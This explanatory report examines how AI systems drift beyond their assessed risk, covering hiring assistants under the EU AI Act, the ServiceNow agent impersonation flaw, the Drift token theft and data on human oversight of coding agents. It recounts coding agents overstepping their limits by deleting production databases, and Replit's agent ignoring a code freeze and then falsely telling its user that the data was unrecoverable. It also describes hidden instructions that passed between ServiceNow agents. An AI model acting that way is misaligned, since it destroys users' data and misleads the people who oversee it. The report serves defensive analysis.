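An HR manager who tells the agent to reject everyone below a certain score has given it a high-risk purpose, and the company is probably the provider. The legal position is less clear if the manager only tells the agent to clear the recruitment mailbox by Friday and it does so by rejecting applicants. In both cases, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes without human involvement.

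Managers can go through similar steps with existing staff. Point 4(b) covers promotion and dismissal, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The Commission reads this to mean that a system that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end can be exempt. A manager who asks the assistant whether to renew the contract is using it for a listed purpose. Failing to promote someone can also count as a decision, but everyday matters such as office space do not.

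### The missing baseline and the missing controls

In CERRE's other hypothetical hiring case, a retailer has a high-risk system that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, using performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never trained or validated it on. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends who would fit the position. CERRE says these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups.

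Unlike the retailer, the company with the office assistant has no original assessment to compare each change with, because nobody assessed the assistant for hiring. It may have a purchasing file that describes an office product, and controls suited to one. The middle column of this table is an assumption about a typical company, and the right-hand column gives the main duties in the Act.

| Control | Likely for an office assistant | Required for a high-risk hiring system |
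|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A security and privacy review before purchase | The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, tests the system and keeps the analysis up to date |
| Data quality | A rule against pasting in trade secrets | The provider examines training and test data for gaps and bias; the deployer makes sure that the data it enters suit the purpose |
| Logging | Chat histories that users can delete | The system records events automatically, and the provider and deployer keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
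| Human oversight | Advice to check the answers | The deployer assigns trained people with the authority to oversee the system |
| Notice to workers | An announcement that the assistant is available | The employer informs affected workers and their representatives before using the system |
| Notice to candidates | None | The employer tells candidates that it is using the system in decisions about them |

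The company could fix the logging by changing a setting, but the lack of a bias test is more serious. A vendor may have tested its assistant thoroughly for accuracy and security without checking whether it ranks equally qualified applicants differently when their names or ages differ. Advice to check the answers does not make up for this. A recruiter can compare a summary with the CV, but has no correct order of 200 candidates to compare a ranking with. A bias may also become visible only across many decisions.

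Applicants have the most reason to object to the assistant's use in hiring but are the least likely to find out about it. Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but a rejected candidate who doesn't know about the assistant has no reason to ask. The recruiters know they are using it in hiring but may not know that the law covers this, and the IT department may hold the chat records but have no reason to read them. The head of HR is the most likely to notice, because the job involves knowing both how the department handles applications and which rules apply to hiring.

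Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, from 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The update requirement would suit a system whose use drifts. But for hiring, the duty covers only public bodies and private providers of public services, so it would probably not apply to the company in CERRE's case. A town council would be covered but might still miss the duty, because a habit that spreads from one recruiter to the next has no obvious deployment date.

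### How common the practice is

Published figures on AI in hiring differ widely. In July 2026, *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported near-universal use. Two months later, *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* (Hale, 2026) reported that most firms had yet to start. Differences in who answered and what counted as using AI could explain much of the gap. *Study* (Mallett, 2025) put the figure at half of HR executives, citing research by Google and the polling company Ipsos. Google sells AI assistants, so it has an interest in making the practice look normal.

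Polls of recruiters may better reflect what staff do. The Russian job-search service SuperJob found that 23% of recruiters used AI in hiring, twice the share of a year earlier, according to CNews' *Почти каждый четвертый рекрутер в России применяет нейросети в подборе персонала* (2026). The Act does not apply to most Russian employers, but the poll shows how quickly such use can grow.

These figures cover AI in hiring generally and do not distinguish a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot from a firm that has bought a specialist screening product. Surveys of firms could also miss CERRE's case, since an employer that has never bought a hiring tool might honestly answer that it does not use AI to hire. A regulator therefore cannot learn from these figures how many general assistants already rank candidates.

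An employer whose recruiters are already using the assistant to rank candidates when the high-risk duties start in December 2027 might claim the exemption for older systems. The claim might not succeed, particularly if the vendor has since replaced the underlying model.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold, which CERRE considers disproportionate, would affect even the smallest employers. A bakery owner who uses a chatbot to compare three applicants could have to complete a conformity assessment for software they cannot inspect. Larger employers might ban the assistant from HR, or avoid asking how their recruiters use it, which would leave applicants no better protected.

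One of the European Commission's examples suggests that the threshold for high risk could be low. A system is exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has defined. If the system itself works out the qualifications from a general description of the job, the Commission considers it high-risk, because the requirements affect who can succeed. Many managers have probably asked a chatbot to do this without thinking of it as recruitment software.

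Applicants can reply that a biased ranking harms them equally whether it comes from an assessed product or a chat window. The Commission justifies the high-risk status of hiring tools by saying that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers have more power and information than candidates. Both reasons apply to a general assistant used in hiring. A high threshold would also favour companies that never formally decide to use AI in hiring. An employer that buys an assessed screening tool has to keep logs and notify candidates, while a competitor that lets its recruiters use the office chatbot does not. EU equality law protects applicants in either case, even before a formal recruitment procedure begins, but they can rely on it only if they suspect discrimination.

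The choice would be easier if employers could take on only some of the duties. The deployer is responsible for much of what applicants lack in CERRE's case: notice, retained logs and a competent person overseeing the system. A small employer could manage these, but not a conformity assessment of another company's assistant. The European Commission's draft would divide the duties roughly this way where the vendor counts as the provider. But most vendors have a strong reason to exclude hiring, since they would otherwise have to make the whole assistant comply. If they do, the employer either takes on all the provider's duties or, if the use counts as misuse, has no high-risk duties.

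CERRE suggests that whether a system counts as high-risk should depend on how much it contributes to the high-risk purpose. This test would cover rankings but not factual summaries, which fits the Commission's examples. Whether it would cover comparison tables is unclear, and an employer would still need to know what its recruiters were asking the assistant to do.

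## ServiceNow's support chatbot after it was connected to AI agents

A vendor can make an existing product riskier by connecting it to something new, even if customers keep using it as before. ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run their internal IT support, did this when it made AI agents reachable through its support chatbot. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider who knew only an employee's email address pose as that employee and give the agents instructions.

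### A chatbot that followed set paths

The chatbot, called Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants and starts a matching workflow that a developer has written in advance, such as filing a support ticket or resetting a password. It can only do tasks that have a workflow. Many companies connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so staff can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow.

When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to establish which service sent it and which employee wrote it. The outside service can identify itself with a fixed secret, like a password. ServiceNow can then automatically link the writer to an employee's account, and the chatbot acts with that employee's permissions. Customers can optionally require a second proof of identity before this step, such as a code from an authenticator app.

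Light identity checks are defensible for a tool that orders laptops. An impostor could start only the predefined workflows, and staff would soon stop using a chatbot that required a code before every question.

### What the agents changed

ServiceNow later released Now Assist AI Agents, an application whose agents are not limited to prepared workflows. To let outside software talk to these agents, ServiceNow added new connections to the chatbot's existing interface and reused the chatbot's way of identifying people. AppOmni found that the new connections came with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could reach the chatbot of any company where the connections were active. It also found that the connections accepted an email address as sufficient proof of identity.

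The weak settings therefore came with the agents, though they were poor practice even for a chatbot. Costello judged that the two weaknesses on their own carried "relatively minimal" risk, because an impostor could send support staff a message that seemed to come from a colleague but could not see the reply. The risk depends on the customer, however, since a workflow that changed something important would have been worth abusing even without agents.

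The agents made the same weaknesses critical. ServiceNow gave every customer of the new application example agents, one of which could create records anywhere in the customer's database, including user accounts. Someone posing as an administrator could use that agent to create a new administrator account.

Two other controls failed. The tool that created records was supposed to wait for the user's approval, but in an attack the impostor would be the one giving it. Costello also found that any active agent could run through the chatbot's interface if the user had the right permissions, although customers generally believed that an agent could run only where they had deployed it. A company might therefore have been exposed through an example agent it had never deployed.

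The EU AI Act would probably have treated the chatbot the same way before and after it was connected to AI agents, since Annex III does not list creating user accounts. A company's own risk tiers could have reflected the change, but only if someone had reopened the chatbot's assessment.

### Disclosure and repair

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, emailed its customers and provided patches for those who run the software themselves. It did not publish the flaw in the public catalogue until 12 January 2026, two days before Costello's article was due. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers with their own servers time to install the patch.

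In MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow states that the flaw "could enable an unauthenticated user to impersonate another user" and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The company rated the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats this score without adding an independent one. ServiceNow's description does not mention that an impersonator could act through agents. However, the company classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category for software that runs with more power than it needs. This category fits an overpowered agent better than a weak identity check.

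ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, as CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in mid-January. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since an impostor's requests would have run under a real employee's name. (Attackers did reportedly exploit a different flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform in July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*.)

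ServiceNow repaired the flaw by replacing the shared secret and withdrawing the example agent. Costello points out that customers can still build an equally powerful agent protected by an equally weak check. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside user is linked to an account, setting up an approval process for new agents, and regularly removing unused ones. ServiceNow's management software can flag agents idle for more than 90 days.

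ServiceNow was in the best position to notice the problem, because it had designed the chatbot, the agents and the connection between them. Its customers could not open the internal workflow that started the agents. "Your hands, for the most part, are quite tied," Costello told The Stack. A customer could still have kept a list of its agents and what each could do, and might then have asked why it needed one that could write to any table.

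### What AppOmni showed and what it inferred

Costello's test showed that someone without a login could obtain a working administrator account. Parts of the explanation are less certain. Some of the code was closed to customers, so Costello used the surrounding code to reconstruct how the agents start. AppOmni also assumed that ServiceNow had chosen the light checks for convenience, which is likely, but ServiceNow has not confirmed it.

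AppOmni warns that an attacker could have reached health records, financial data and Social Security numbers. It did not take any such data itself, but the warning is sound for customers who keep that data in ServiceNow, because an administrator can read almost everything there. AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, also calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that claim is harder to assess. It reports that nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the two affected products. That figure indicates how widely the products are used, but not how many companies had the vulnerable connections switched on.

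In related research, AppOmni found that ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams that could find one another and pass on work within the team. A user with few permissions could hide instructions in a data field, and when a more senior user's agent later read the field, it could have a stronger agent carry them out. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against hidden instructions turned on. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow said this behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation. Customers can change the settings, but under the defaults, a company that adds a powerful agent also makes it available to the weaker agents it already has, including any that read text from strangers.

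### Drift's access tokens

A connection to another system can be dangerous even if the chatbot has no agents behind it. Companies use Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, to talk to potential buyers on their websites. To save those conversations as sales leads, Drift connects to the company's Salesforce account, which stores customer records. It connects using an access token, a digital key that lets one service into another without a password.

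In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated for Salesloft. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, Mandiant found that the attackers had been inside Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers store code, from March to June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that customers had entrusted to Drift.

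*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reported that attackers stole Salesforce data from at least 8 to 18 August. They exported records of support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. The investigators believe that collecting these credentials was the main aim. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens they used were valid.

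The attackers' access also extended beyond Salesforce. The investigators found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure, Amazon's storage service and OpenAI among the services whose tokens the attackers had taken.

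A Google analyst told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while The Hacker News (2025) counted only the companies that had confirmed an impact, 22 by early September. Many companies lost mostly business contact details, but the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple said the attackers had accessed customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had the text of its support cases stolen. Customers sometimes paste passwords or access keys into these cases, so a chat tool on a website could expose the systems of people who had never used it. Cloudflare apologised and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

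The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) argues that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs, and that companies rarely review such permissions after granting them. This is an industry opinion, not a Mandiant finding, but it is consistent with what the attackers exported. Salesloft's *Commitment to Customer Security* (2025) lists better encryption, more frequent replacement of secrets and stricter access to its source code. These measures make tokens harder to steal but do not reduce the access a stolen token gives.

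Published accounts do not show how customers had rated Drift as a supplier, or whether its access had grown since they approved it. The theft is therefore strong evidence of how far a chatbot's connections can reach, but weaker evidence of tier drift than the ServiceNow case.

### When agents share the work

In both cases the connections changed what someone could reach through a chatbot. Connecting agents can also change how they behave, even if none of them gains new access. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on the same jobs. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

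One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allowed it to treat only 14. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to miss.

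Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team does on another task.

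Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to somebody else. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. Every coder could run the finished program and edit the shared files, but the coders tended to stay within their own part. On average, an agent noticed the harm to patients in about 27% of the teams' runs.

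A statistical analysis of the runs supports this explanation. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap between single agents and teams.

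Some obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. On the sepsis job, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agents' average.

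The researchers chose both programming jobs because earlier work had found a gap there, and they tested only Claude models. They did not study a chatbot that hands requests to agents, so their figures cannot be applied directly to ServiceNow. But the figures show that an assessment of one agent may no longer be accurate once that agent becomes part of a team, even if its model stays the same.

### Reviewing both ends of a connection

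A ServiceNow customer who reviewed the new agent application by itself might well have passed it, because the agent that created records waited for approval and used only the permissions of the person giving the order. The chatbot might also have passed a separate review, since its workflows could do only what developers had written. A reviewer would have found the danger only by following the path from an unknown sender, through the chatbot, to the agent.

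When a company adds agents behind a chatbot, the chatbot's assessment is therefore the one that most needs reopening. A reviewer can start at each point that accepts outside input, follow every connection to the most powerful action it can lead to, and ask whether the weakest check along the way is strong enough for that action. At ServiceNow, an email address was enough to create an administrator account. An inventory like the one Dutta and Moharir propose would help, provided each connection appears in the records of both components.

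Tracing every path would be slow in a company with hundreds of connected applications. A workable compromise might be to reassess the older system only when a new connection lets it change records, spend money, grant permissions or read confidential data. Coding agents with excessive permissions and chained medical systems need similar checks.

A company can reopen an assessment without moving the whole chatbot to a higher tier. It could let staff order laptops as before and require a second proof of identity only when a request would start a powerful agent. If several agents share a job, the company should also test the finished result and make someone responsible for it. The customer can't do any of this without knowing about the connection, so a vendor that adds one in an update needs to announce what its existing product can now reach.

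## Coding agents with access to live systems: PocketOS, Amazon and Replit

Unlike ServiceNow's chatbot, which became more dangerous when its vendor connected it to something new, a coding agent can become more dangerous without any new connection, because it works on a developer's computer and can use the passwords and keys it finds there. The risk then depends largely on how closely people check what the agent does, and developers have given up those checks one at a time.

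### From suggesting lines to running commands

The first widely used AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. A suggestion entered the program only after the developer saw it and pressed a key to accept it.

Assistants then began to edit files themselves. A developer asks for a change, the assistant makes it in perhaps a dozen files, and the developer looks through a list of the differences. The developer no longer checks each line, and a long list is easy to skim. At this stage, though, the new code still does nothing until somebody runs it.

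Next, vendors let assistants run commands, so the assistants could test their own code, read the error messages and try again. Until then, developers had run every program themselves and seen the result before choosing the next step. A permission prompt before each command replaced that check, but users can turn the prompts off.

Coding agents gained access to live systems last. Software teams usually test changes in a staging environment, a copy kept separate from production, which is the version customers use. A change normally reaches production only after a colleague has reviewed it and it has passed automatic tests. An agent with credentials for production can bypass both. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 companies were marketing their products as agents that could write, edit and deploy production code. They were also selling them to people who cannot program. In "vibe coding",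 users describe what they want in ordinary language and leave the code to the agent, and many of them could not judge the agent's changes even if they read them.

A company that approved the earliest version of a coding assistant would have asked about code quality, copyright and source code leaks, but would have had little reason to ask what the assistant could delete.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

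PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a login credential that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a database. It found the access token it needed for this in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation, including deleting volumes.

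The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request was to delete a volume that held the production database. The API required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

The next morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

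More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, when Crane posted the news, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the instructions it had broken, including a rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession. The list is good evidence of which instructions the agent had been given, but weaker evidence of why it deleted the volume, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Crane does not mention a permission prompt, so it is unclear whether someone at PocketOS had turned the prompts off.

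### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches Crane's on the sequence of events but differs on how much Railway's design was to blame.

Crane writes that customers could not restrict a Railway token at all and had been asking for years for a way to do so. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers several levels of access and that PocketOS's token had the broadest, covering everything in the account. Narrower tokens can be limited to one project or to one environment within it. He concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions limits on what a token can do only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf.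 A token created to manage the live site's domains could therefore probably still have been used to delete its database.

They also disagree about backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The disaster backups explain how the data could survive, but they did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning.

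Railway had a better safeguard on its website, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the API took effect at once. This difference was reasonable when the API's users were mostly scripts, whose authors had decided in advance what to delete. Then developers began to give agents access to the same API, and it drifted out of its assessed baseline without anyone changing it. Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

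Railway was best placed to notice this, because it knew what its tokens could do and which deletions were permanent. PocketOS could have searched its project folders for forgotten keys and kept a recent backup with another company. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He argues more generally that written instructions to a model are only advisory, so the barrier has to be in the token or the API. The case supports him, because PocketOS had added its own safety rules to Cursor's and was using what Crane considered the best model on the market.

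Railway now recommends that agents connect through a new service, which it had promoted the day before the deletion. Crane says the service has the same weak access rules. Abdelwahab says it uses short-lived tokens, lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach, and offers a fixed set of tools, so an agent cannot "go rogue". The last claim is overstated, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. But a service that leaves no tokens on the developer's computer would at least remove the kind of key the agent found.

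### Replit's shared database

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was vibe coding an app for the community, and by the ninth day the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself.

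The agent at PocketOS reached production with a key from an unrelated file. Replit's agent didn't need one, because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use. Deleting a table is harmless on the first day of a project, when it contains invented names. By the ninth day the table contained real names, and the agent still had permission to delete it. The risk had grown with the data, but no setting had changed that might have prompted a review. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that testing and live use shared a database. Replit knew this, but may not have known when a particular customer's experiment had become a business tool.

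Like PocketOS's safety rules, the freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and nothing blocked the agent from ignoring it. SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced separate databases for development and production, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's current documentation describes the separation as standard, with the agent's sessions using the development database and a published app using another. Separate databases are a stronger control than a warning because they work even if the agent ignores what the user wrote. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode amounts to a real code freeze, since a user has to leave it to get any work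 done.

### Amazon's Kiro

PocketOS and Lemkin were small customers who relied on a vendor's defaults. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, had written its own agent, Kiro, and routinely required a second person to approve changes.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes to a system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Kiro set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Employees told the newspaper for an earlier article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's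 approval, but in this case they did not. A senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and another linked to AI tools were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and it denied that a second event had affected AWS.

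Amazon is right that Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the permissions, but they explain only why the deletion was possible. A company gives an engineer a powerful role assuming the engineer will think before using all of its permissions. When the engineer passes the role to an agent, the agent gets the same access, but that assumption may no longer hold. A second person's approval would have been useful at that point.

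Amazon seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it later made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The rule adds little protection if one engineer's agent can approve another's changes.

Amazon called reports of further approval requirements in its retail business false. Its shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents and said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off such changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that an internal document seen by CNBC promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The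 note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a rule that already existed, so the AWS peer review is the only change that both Amazon and the press confirm.

Amazon also said that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer carried out every step but followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

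### Outside the high-risk tier

Other users have lost data in similar ways. In early 2026 a coding agent deleted the live course database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Another agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling a type of Windows folder link, as reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A third reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

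Such agents would not normally be high-risk under the EU AI Act, however much damage they can do, because Annex III does not list writing or maintaining software. An agent could be high-risk if its provider intended it as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but vendors sell coding agents as general tools. A company that classifies its coding agent as a developer tool may not have planned to reassess the risk itself either.

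### How much autonomy developers give their agents

The incidents show what can happen when checks are missing, but not how often developers remove them. The best figures on this come from Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, which uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, they had a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls and could not see how one call led to the next. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

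Experienced users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The researchers conclude that users continue to oversee the agent as they gain experience, but switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

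The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, and the growth was in the longest turns. At the start of October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were giving the agent longer jobs and that better models were not the only cause. The threshold fell somewhat after mid-January. The researchers suspect this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

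Among the other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all calls seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample, some of which may have been tests.

The study covers one company's models, and its most detailed findings come from one product that people use almost entirely for programming. The length of a turn is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. The researchers found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower than 87% and 67%. They also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards.

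Newer figures suggest that manual approval has continued to decline. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. In October Anthropic announced that automatic screening, by then the default on several Claude Code plans, would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. The February study measured how quickly users moved away from manual approval, but many new users now never start with it.

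### Justified trust or fading vigilance

One explanation for these figures is that developers have learned what their agents do well and stopped checking things that rarely go wrong. Another is that they have grown tired of checking.

Some evidence suggests that users' trust in coding agents is justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users also seem to save their attention for larger decisions. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

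The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users are catching dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't stop an action that takes nine seconds unless the user happens to be watching.

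Anthropic's August report includes a more direct test of vigilance. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

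The decline within a session is consistent with fading vigilance, since the commands were no less dangerous later on. But a rate of 17% near the start means that most testers were barely checking even then. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify the new default. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the screening would probably still outperform more careful users.

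The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the Challenger disaster and called it the normalisation of deviance. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor came to accept the damage as normal, although the safe returns did not prove that it was tolerable. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

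A developer who approves commands without reading them gets the same kind of reassurance. If someone has completed 750 sessions without a disaster, and sessions are independent and equally risky, the disaster rate could still be as high as one in 250 sessions at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of 750 clean sessions in a row is 0.996 to the power of 750, or about 5%. Few companies would accept losing a production database that often. Experience can justify trust in how an agent handles common tasks, where mistakes turn up every week and the user learns from them, but it is much weaker evidence about rare and irreversible actions. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which gives rare events many chances to occur.

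Both explanations therefore seem to be partly true, for different kinds of action, though the incidents are not conclusive. Nobody at PocketOS had knowingly trusted the agent with production, and Lemkin had repeatedly warned his agent. Amazon's case comes closest to normalisation of deviance, because a normal approval step was missing and an employee thought the result was foreseeable. But one or two outages are not enough to show that skipping the step had become a habit.

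Going back to requiring human approval for every command would probably not help much, and Anthropic's researchers advise regulators against it. Anthropic reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the figures give no reason to think manual approval is safer.

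The screening still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but that works only if the user knows that a change will affect production, and PocketOS had given its agent a task in staging.

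## Chatbots with memory and the laws on AI companions

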